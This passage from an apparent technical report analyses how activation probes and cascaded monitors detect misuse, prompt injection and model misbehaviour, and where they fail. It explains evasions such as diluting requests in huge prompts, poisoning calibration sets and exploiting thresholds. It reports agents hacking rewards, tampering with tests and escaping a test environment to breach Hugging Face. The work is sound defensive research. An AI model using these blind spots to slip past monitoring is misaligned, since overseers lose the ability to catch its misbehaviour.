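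The labels used to train the logistic regression are a bigger worry, because they record which adapter was running, regardless of whether a particular answer was a hack. The two adapters were trained on different datasets, so they may differ in tone, length and subject as well as honesty, and narrow fine-tuning can leave traces even on unrelated text. The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking examples, fairly steadily on Falcon and Llama, but a probe that only recognised the dataset would show the same rise. The monitor's agreement with GPT-4o is some evidence against this explanation, but GPT-4o judged only the text, so it can't confirm a hack that the text doesn't show.

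The study adds evidence about when the score changes during a model's written reasoning. Llama's score was high early and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late when few training examples were hacks and stayed more even when many were. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens, so a developer who checked only the start of each answer would do better on Llama than on Qwen.

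Averaging over the whole answer can also hide a late signal. If the score is 0.2 for the first 384 tokens and 0.9 for the last 128, the average is 0.375, below the threshold of 0.5. The problem is far worse in an agent's run of several hundred thousand tokens.

### Why long inputs defeat simple probes

The best measurements of this effect come from probes that detect misuse by users. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini. A person who read the whole prompt would usually find the harmful request, so these results show what probes cost to run and how often they err, but provide little evidence about anomalies that the text conceals.

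Suppose a probe gives each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request a score of 10 and every other token a score of −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average score is 4.5, far above the −1 of a harmless prompt. If the attacker pastes the same request into 900,000 tokens of code, the average falls to −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, even though the request's tokens still score 10 each.

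An attention probe is meant to solve this by learning how much weight to give each token. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight in the short prompt. In the long prompt they have only 1.6%, because the small weights of the 899,900 ordinary tokens add up, and the score is −0.82.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids dilution but gives harmless text more chances to cause a false alarm. A probe that misfires once per million tokens has a 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and a 59% chance of flagging one of 900,000.

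The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. Text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single odd token counts for less than it would if scored alone. The table compares this probe with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that judged the prompts. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

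| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.07% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Highest token per head, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 6.04% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
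| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The linear probe that averages its scores across tokens performs respectably on short prompts but misses almost every long attack, a failure that tests on short prompts alone would not reveal. The probe that uses the highest token score raises false alarms on four in five harmless long prompts.

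All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts as well cut its miss rate on long attacks to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe did nearly as well without training on long prompts, which suggests that the older probes failed on long inputs mainly because of how they combined their token scores. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and agents' tasks often span several turns too.

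The monitor's false alarm rate also depends heavily on the kind of prompts it receives. The rate on harmless security questions, which include requests to review code for vulnerabilities, was almost ten times the rate on short ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues accepted this difference when they chose the threshold, weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as those on security questions, which is sensible for a general chatbot. A security company whose staff used the same monitor would get false alarms on about one in fifteen harmless prompts.

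### What a second stage can remove

Even a false alarm rate of 0.7% produces 7,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts, which is too many if each one blocks a user or calls out an engineer. Developers therefore use the probe to decide which cases get a more resource-intensive check.

In the base-rate example from the first section, a detector ran on a million cases, caught 95 of 100 anomalies and raised 9,999 false alarms. Suppose a second detector, which takes more compute, checks all 10,094 alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. If the two detectors' errors are independent, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Precision rises from under 1% to 47%, and the second detector runs on only about 1% of the cases.

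The second stage also makes it reasonable to lower the first threshold. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the same probe could catch 99 of the 100 anomalies at a false-positive rate of 5%. It would pass on about 50,000 false alarms, and the second stage would leave 94 true alarms and 500 false ones. Catching four more anomalies would therefore add 400 false alarms at the end and require five times as much reviewing in the second stage. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed case would be.

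Anthropic's system against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, has similar proportions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations at every layer during each conversation, mainly to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The whole system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe had flagged.

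That 0.05% is a refusal rate, and some of the refused requests may have been real attacks. If almost all the traffic was harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, or 500 per million. An earlier Anthropic system with two language-model classifiers and no probe refused slightly fewer requests, 0.036%. The probe's clearest advantage over that system was that it cut compute by a factor of about eight. Compared with running a single classifier on every exchange, the reduction was about 40-fold.

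Probes take far less computation than a separate monitoring model because they reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. Kramár and colleagues similarly estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model does.

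The Gemini version uses two thresholds. It accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in cost.

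### When both stages make the same mistakes

The example's counts of 90 true alarms and 100 false alarms assume that the two stages make errors independently, which is unlikely for real detectors. A conversation about a thriller in which someone builds a bomb may mislead both a probe and a text classifier for the same reason. If the second stage kept 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain alongside the 90 true alarms, and precision would be about 8%.

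Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence that combining a probe with a language model helps. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. But because this comparison used attempted attacks, it doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same ordinary conversations, which the 1% depends on.

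A second stage that reads text can discard hidden anomalies that the probe has caught. Suppose 30 of the 95 anomalies that the probe catches leave no sign in the text. The reviewer will clear nearly all of those 30 as false alarms, so about 62 true alarms will survive instead of 90. The lost alarms are the ones the developer needed a probe to catch.

Anthropic's design partly avoids this, because the probe keeps a vote after it has passed a case on:

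final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 6 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.95. With a threshold of 0, the system would refuse the exchange even though the classifier's score is below the threshold. If the probe gave 2 instead, the final score would be −0.25 and the system would allow the exchange. A developer looking for hidden anomalies could use the same rule, but it would keep more of the probe's false alarms.

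### OpenAI's random sample

OpenAI applies a longer sequence of checks to its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The checks are meant to detect misbehaviour by the model, such as deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation, so this system is closer to Goodfire's than to the misuse filters.

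According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes did not flag. The company does this because it is still testing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

Reviewing a 5% sample of unflagged cases is a poor way to catch rare misses. In the example with the lower threshold, the probe misses one anomaly among about 950,000 unflagged cases. A 5% sample contains about 47,500 of those cases and has a 5% chance of including the anomaly. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of normal cases, the review also adds about 475 false alarms, nearly doubling the total.

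The sample is much better at revealing kinds of misbehaviour that the probes miss entirely. Suppose one such kind occurs in 1,000 of the million cases. About 50 of those would be in the sample, and a reviewer that recognises 95% of them would find 47 or 48. OpenAI could then estimate how many the probes missed overall and retrain them. Without the sample, the reviewer would see only cases that the probes could already detect.

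This works only if the misbehaviour recurs. The chance that the sample includes at least one missed case reaches 95% only after 59 such cases, so sampling is no protection against a single irreversible act. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company's monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. The reviewer also works from the agent's conversation, reasoning and tool use, so the sample can expose a blind spot only if the behaviour shows up there.

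OpenAI sends some of its most sensitive work straight to the reviewer, without using the probes as a filter. NDTV Profit reports that this applies to the reinforcement learning runs of OpenAI's most advanced models and to internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex. This removes the risk that a probe will wrongly clear a case, but the reviewer has to examine all of this work.

The later stages deal with false alarms by gathering more evidence. The investigative agent can read the rest of the monitored agent's history, check what an evaluation was meant to test, and run code in isolation. For sensitive work, the next stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. These records make the stages' errors more independent, because a misleading transcript doesn't change the network logs. They help with actions such as an unauthorised connection,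 but they can't confirm that an agent recognised a test or copied an answer from memory, since neither needs to leave a trace outside the model.

OpenAI tested the strengthened system by replaying a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The sequence of checks can therefore catch a flagrant case that its designers already knew about, but the replay doesn't show how much the probes contributed. Diario TI notes that OpenAI published no detection rates.

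False alarms still limit what OpenAI can do with the results. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the training of OpenAI's most advanced models can reach someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work reach people during office hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal Codex traffic.

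## How the cases define normal and what their false alarms mean

A detector's alarm usually means that an activation differs from a baseline someone chose. The table lists the baseline for each of the main cases.

| Case | Baseline | Knowledge of the anomaly required | Error measure reported | Could the output reveal the anomaly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering and spectral scores on training data | The same data, assumed to be mostly clean | A limit on its share of the data | Poison left after filtering; trigger success | Often, through wrong labels or repeated answers |
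| Yes/no probe on sleeper agents | One question answered both ways | A guess at a related question | AUROC | Not before the answer; afterwards, through insecure code |
| Apollo's deception probe | Honest and deceptive instructions | That it is deception | AUROC; detection at 1% false positives on chat | Only to someone who knew the facts |
| SAE features in GPT-4o | The model before fine-tuning | Examples of misaligned answers | Separation of misaligned from aligned models | Usually, though a standard test missed one case |
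| SAE features in Claude | A calibration set of transcripts | A list of concepts | None, only individual episodes | The action, but not always how Claude represented it |
| Outlier scores on quirky models | Easy questions with trusted names | None | AUROC | Not where both characters give the same answer |
| Functional attribution | Trusted examples | None | AUROC | Yes in the main language-model tests |
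| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model trained to imitate the suspect | None, but some test prompts must come close to the trigger | Ranking quality; z-scores | Yes on the trigger, no on nearby prompts |
| WeightWatch | The base model's weights and past traffic | None | Detection and false-positive rates | Usually, once triggered |
| Natural language autoencoder on Claude | Real conversations, as a rough check | That it is recognition of a test | Share of transcripts flagged | Not where Claude left it unstated |
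| Goodfire's probe on agents | Honest and cheating code | That it is reward hacking | Hacks that readers of the reasoning missed | Sometimes; copying from memory leaves no trace |
| Probes on Gemini | Labelled attacks and harmless prompts | That it is a request for a cyberattack | False alarms and misses for each kind of prompt | The prompt itself reveals it |

The cases differ most in how much the user must already know about the anomaly. But in every case, a mistake about what counts as normal affects all later alarms.

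The most detailed error rates are for anomalies that were easy to see. Kramár and colleagues could measure errors on nine kinds of prompt because security experts could read and label many of the prompts. Anthropic had no such labels for what Claude recognised but did not state. The quirky models come closest to combining a hidden anomaly with correct labels, but Johnston and colleagues reported only AUROCs.

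### Harmless changes that move an activation

Normal activations are hard to define because many harmless things change them. Topic and wording probably matter most. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found the main directions in which a model's activations vary as it plays different characters. On ordinary chat, these directions explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in three models. The researchers think the rest probably includes the content and syntax of the replies.

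There is less evidence about language. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built TaskTracker, which detects instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. On the model Mixtral 8x7B, clean documents scored 0.55 on average, and documents with a hidden English instruction scored 1.35. Translating the instruction into German, French, Italian, Spanish or Arabic lowered the average to 1.20. The documents themselves stayed in English, so the experiment doesn't show how often harmless text in another language would cause a false alarm.

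Prompt length strongly affected one of the Gemini probes, which uses the highest moving average of its token scores. It flagged 1.01% of short ordinary prompts but 13.55% of very long harmless ones.

TaskTracker's scores also depended on position and were higher when the hidden instruction came at the end of the document. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos strongly rotate the activation at the misspelt token without changing how the model reads the request, and that the effect fades quickly over later tokens. A probe that reads a single token is therefore vulnerable to a typo at or just before that token.

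Fine-tuning can move every activation at once. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts on Mistral 7B and set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate. They then fine-tuned the model for only 25 steps. The false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of about 1.6 on average across layers after training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and by a factor of about 10 after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

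The difference came mostly from the direction of the change. With each entry measured in its standard deviations, the average harmless activation moved by 29 after training on Alpaca and by 51 after training on the safety data. Both changes were almost at right angles to the probe's direction, with cosines of about 0.001 and 0.04. The movement along the probe's direction, which is the length of the change times the cosine, was about 0.04 for Alpaca and 2.1 for the safety data.

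Both changes would have altered an outlier score. If the 4,096 entries were independent, the move of 29 would add about 840 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which normally varies by only about 91. Nearly every harmless prompt would then look anomalous after a fine-tune that hardly affected the linear probe.

### A few enormous coordinates

Some entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, while the median size was about 0.2. These massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Mistral 7B, which EleutherAI used for its quirky models, commas and words such as "of" can have them too.

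Massive activations are almost the same whatever the input text, so they carry almost no information about the prompt. Replacing them with their average values in LLaMA2-7B left its accuracy on a set of standard tests at 68.9%. Setting them to zero cut it to 36.8%, so the model still depends on them.

The massive coordinates can still dominate a detector. Suppose two first-token activations both have the values 2,557 and −1,507 in those coordinates, and their other 4,094 entries have a typical size of 0.4 and are unrelated. Their cosine similarity is 0.9999, so a cosine score would barely reflect the difference. With ordinary distance, variation in the largest coordinate can outweigh differences in the other entries, because its standard deviation between texts is 141, over five times their combined length.

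The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this variation, but only if the trusted set includes it. If every trusted activation comes from a question mark, the massive coordinate might have a standard deviation of 0.5. A harmless prompt that ends with its first full stop could then be more than 5,000 standard deviations from the trusted mean. Measuring every prompt at the same token of a fixed template avoids this false alarm, as does leaving out the massive coordinates.

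Whether a detector encounters massive activations also depends on which layer it reads. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that they appear in the 7th of Qwen3 8B's 36 layers and disappear in the last two, where the model adds values of the opposite sign. Most detectors use the layers in between. Newer model designs may reduce these activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found a largest coordinate of 17,536 in an ordinary version of Pythia-410M, a small research model, and 378 in a version with gated attention, which can scale down what attention adds to the stream.

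### Estimating 4,096 dimensions from 1,000 examples

The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the trusted data's covariance matrix, and with too few examples that inverse does not exist. For example, two trusted activations with two entries each, (0, 0) and (2, 2), vary only along the line that joins them, so their standard deviation at right angles to that line is zero. The activation (1.1, 0.9) is only 0.14 off the line, but dividing 0.14 by zero gives an infinite distance.

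The same thing happens with 1,000 activations of 4,096 entries each. Their differences from the mean span at most 999 directions, so the covariance matrix has rank at most 999 and the measured variance is zero in at least 3,097 directions.

One remedy is to project the data onto only the directions with some measured variance. Johnston and colleagues did this for their likelihood-ratio score because they had few examples relative to the number of dimensions. This makes the calculation work, but it misses any change in the other directions. A change in a random direction would keep, on average, only 24% of its squared length, so a shift of eight standard deviations would look like one of about four.

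Shrinkage keeps every direction by mixing the measured covariance with a matrix that has the same variance everywhere:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ_measured + αvI

Here v is the average measured variance per dimension, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. Any α above zero makes the matrix invertible.

But the choice of α changes what the score measures. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 4,096 directions. With 1,000 examples, the measured variance averages about 4.1 in 999 directions and is zero in the others. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 changes these variances to 3.8 and 0.1. Moving an activation one unit in any direction should add 1 to its squared distance, but it adds about 0.26 in a direction the examples cover and 10 in one they miss. The score would then mostly measure how far an activation lies outside the directions the trusted set covers, which is where harmless novelty may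 lie.

A formula by Ledoit and Wolf calculates α from the data to minimise the expected error in the covariance estimate. In this example, α would be close to 1. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) describes shrinkage as a compromise with the identity matrix, which has very little estimation error but can badly misrepresent the structure of the data.

Collecting slightly more examples than dimensions doesn't solve the problem. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) warns that the estimate is unstable unless examples greatly outnumber dimensions. With 8,192 examples and a true variance of 1 everywhere, the measured variances would still range from about 0.09 to 2.9.

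*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) measured the effect on detecting requests that a chatbot was not built to handle. The activations had 768 entries. The AUROC was 0.85 with a covariance estimated from 60 examples and 0.99 with one estimated from about 30,000, although the model had learned from the same few examples in both cases. In the main comparison on the same dataset, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 without any more data. At a threshold that caught 95% of the requests the chatbot was not built to handle, shrinkage reduced false alarms from 36% to 19%. On another dataset, with 1,500 examples, shrinkage made no real difference.

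### A narrow or a broad trusted set

Suppose a company wants to monitor a coding agent. It could build the trusted set from 5,000 runs in which an engineer confirmed that the agent had properly fixed a Python bug. A run in which the agent honestly translates a payroll program from COBOL would then look anomalous, because the set contains nothing like it. The company could instead use a million runs from last month, which would include COBOL. But nobody has checked them all, and in some the agent may have tampered with its tests.

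The harm from those runs depends on the score. Suppose tampering moves an activation by eight standard deviations in one direction. If 1% of the trusted runs involve tampering, a new case is still 6.2 of the contaminated set's standard deviations from its mean. If 10% do, the distance falls to 2.8, which is much harder to tell from ordinary variation.

A score based on nearest neighbours can fail with far less contamination. If it compares each run with its ten nearest neighbours, ten similar cases of tampering among the million runs may be enough to make the next case look normal. Such a score is useful because it can accept many separate kinds of normal work, including rare ones like COBOL, but it will accept a rare kind of misbehaviour just as easily.

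### The model before it reads outside text

TaskTracker avoids part of this problem by using the same model, earlier in the same conversation, as the baseline. Its target is prompt injection. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to do something else. Abdelnabi and colleagues record the activation at the last token when the model has received only the user's task, and again when it has also received the page. They then subtract:

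change = h(task and page) − h(task)

A linear probe learns to separate the changes produced by clean pages from those produced by pages with an added instruction.

Suppose the activation is (5, 2) after one user's task and (−3, 1) after another's. Reading clean pages might change these to (5.3, 2.1) and (−2.8, 1.2). The activations are far apart because the tasks differ, but the changes, (0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2), are similar. A page with an injected instruction might change the first activation to (5.4, 6), and that change of (0.4, 4) would be unusual for either user.

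The probe's AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models tested, even though the test data included jailbreaks and malicious instructions and the training data had neither. The probe also passed a test designed to check that it wasn't just responding to questions in general. That test used two kinds of page containing the same question, only one of which told the model to answer it. On a small Phi-3 model, the AUROC was close to chance in the early layers and 0.997 in a later one.

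The probe performed worse on a private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, several languages, unusual encodings and subtler injections. Its AUROC fell to 0.934, below the 0.959 of a commercial text classifier, but rose to 0.989 after the researchers retrained the probe on similar data.

Even with the baseline, harmless features of the page can raise the score. When the researchers asked Mixtral to summarise real ChatGPT conversations, which are full of requests to a chatbot, the average score was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for injected ones. These scores come from a small network trained to measure the change, not from the linear probe. Firmly telling the model to ignore instructions in the conversation lowered the conversations' average to 0.54.

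The researchers conclude that the score reflects which instructions the model is likely to attend to. If so, some of the high scores on real conversations would be justified warnings. But injections that the model obeyed scored similarly to those it ignored, so a high score is weak evidence that the model will act on an instruction.

TaskTracker would also miss an anomaly already present in the first activation. For example, if the user's own request triggers a backdoor, the subtraction may remove much of the evidence.

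### Drift from the usual persona

The Assistant Axis uses a model's ordinary assistant character as the baseline. Lu and colleagues asked three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to answer questions as themselves and as 275 other characters, such as a jester or an oracle. The axis v is the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the other characters. A reply's position along the axis is its average activation projected onto v.

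They then generated conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to their usual position when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, so whether an alarm on this axis went off would often depend on the topic.

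The further a reply drifted from the ordinary assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to a dangerous question in the next turn. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, so a monitor that measured only distance would give them similar scores, even though the demon gave more harmful answers.

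The axis may be more useful for correcting the model than for raising alarms. Activation capping changes an activation only when its position is below a limit τ:

h → h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and τ is 5, an activation at 2 along v moves up to 5, and one at 7 stays at 7. Applying this limit at several layers cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four capability tests. The limit that worked best was close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies, so using it as an alarm threshold would flag roughly half of those replies.

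### Why a 1% threshold does not carry over

A false-positive rate depends on the traffic used to measure it. The Gemini probe with a moving average flagged about 1% of short ordinary prompts, 14% of very long ones, and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The 75% figure is rough, since it appears to come from only about 60 conversations. If 98% of traffic were short ordinary prompts and each of the other two kinds made up 1%, the overall rate would be 1.9%, and those two kinds would cause nearly half of the false alarms.

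The threshold is uncertain even if the traffic never changes. With 1,000 harmless prompts for calibration, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate lies near the tenth-highest score, and the actual rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. A developer could set separate thresholds for long prompts, security questions and other groups, but each group would need its own calibration set of this size. Attackers could also try to make their requests resemble the group with the most lenient threshold.

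Updating the model can make a threshold unsuitable without changing the AUROC. Suppose harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives. If an update raises every score by 1, the false-positive rate becomes 9%, but the AUROC stays at 0.98 because the ranking of the scores is the same.

Shire and Kim found this effect in real updates. When the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. A later update to the chat model had the opposite effect, cutting the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 74% to 37%, again with little change in AUROC. Across 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. Most of the large rises came from replacing a base model with a chat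 model, so routine updates may do less damage. However, the two groups of tests also presented the prompts differently.

The simplest check is to keep the harmless calibration prompts and run them through every new version of the model. In all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim reset the threshold on these prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target, with no new labels. But the stored prompts have to resemble current traffic, and harmless prompts can't show directly whether the probe still detects harmful ones. In one experiment, an attacker who controlled the update reduced detection of one kind of harmful prompt without setting off checks on false alarms or AUROC. A small set of labelled harmful prompts, reserved for this purpose, did reveal the change.

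Recent traffic is more representative than old prompts, but it may contain the behaviour that the developer wants to detect. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 calibration prompts with harmful prompts that scored very highly. These became the ten highest scores, which raised the 1% threshold above nearly all other scores, and the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A trusted set that is clean enough for estimating an average can therefore still contain too many harmful prompts for setting a 1% threshold.

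### Choosing the best layer afterwards

A researcher who tests 32 layers and reports the best one will usually get an AUROC above 0.5 even if there is nothing to detect. With 100 anomalies and 100 normal cases, chance alone gives each layer's AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the layers were independent, the best of 32 would average about 0.58 instead of 0.5. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the actual increase is smaller, but it grows if the researcher also tries several anomaly scores.

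AUROC depends on the layer. On Johnston and colleagues' hemispheres task, where Llama never learned Bob's behaviour, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.513 across individual layers and reached 0.517 with all layers combined, but layer 10 alone reached 0.616. TaskTracker's figure of at least 0.99 applies to the better layers, as its AUROC on Llama 3 70B was 0.994 at layer 15 but 0.933 at the last layer.

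Choosing the layer on one set of labelled cases and reporting the result on another keeps the choice from inflating the result. Kramár and colleagues chose among random starting points for their probes in this way, training 100 versions of each probe and keeping the one that did best on validation data. This usually reduced the final error only slightly compared with a typical version. The version that did best on the test data was often much better, so choosing that one would have exaggerated the probes' quality. A developer with only normal examples can't compare layers this way and has to combine them or fix one in advance.

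### Normal examples alone, or labels as well

The main argument for detectors that need only normal examples is that nobody has to foresee the anomaly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report the highest scores for such a detector, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 for functional attribution on language-model backdoors. The best evidence on anomalies that an answer doesn't reveal comes from quantum entropy, which scored 0.926 on Mistral, although that method also used the unlabelled test cases. A misconception probe scored only 0.629 on the same questions, but its labels missed the anomaly, so the result doesn't show how well a probe could do with the right labels.

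Labels help because they show which of thousands of directions matters. A detector trained with labels can also detect kinds of attack that were not in its training data, as TaskTracker did. The strongest result on hidden states is FAR.AI's AUROC of 99.5% on the same denial from two models, though its detector was not a linear probe.

False alarms from a deception probe are also often easier to identify than those from an outlier score. A reviewer checking a reply flagged by the probe knows to look for deception and can often recognise that the model was only writing fiction. An outlier score shows only that something about the reply is unusual, so if the text looks ordinary, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the cause is a hidden process, an unfamiliar topic or punctuation such as a full stop.

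For known behaviours with good examples, a labelled probe is therefore usually the better choice, while a normal-only detector is more useful for finding behaviours that nobody has labelled yet. The two can also work together. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that someone who has already collected anomalies could treat a new case's correlation with those anomalies as evidence against it, as well as checking its correlation with trusted examples. A normal-only detector could find the first anomalies, but someone would have to confirm that they were real, which is hardest when the output shows nothing wrong.
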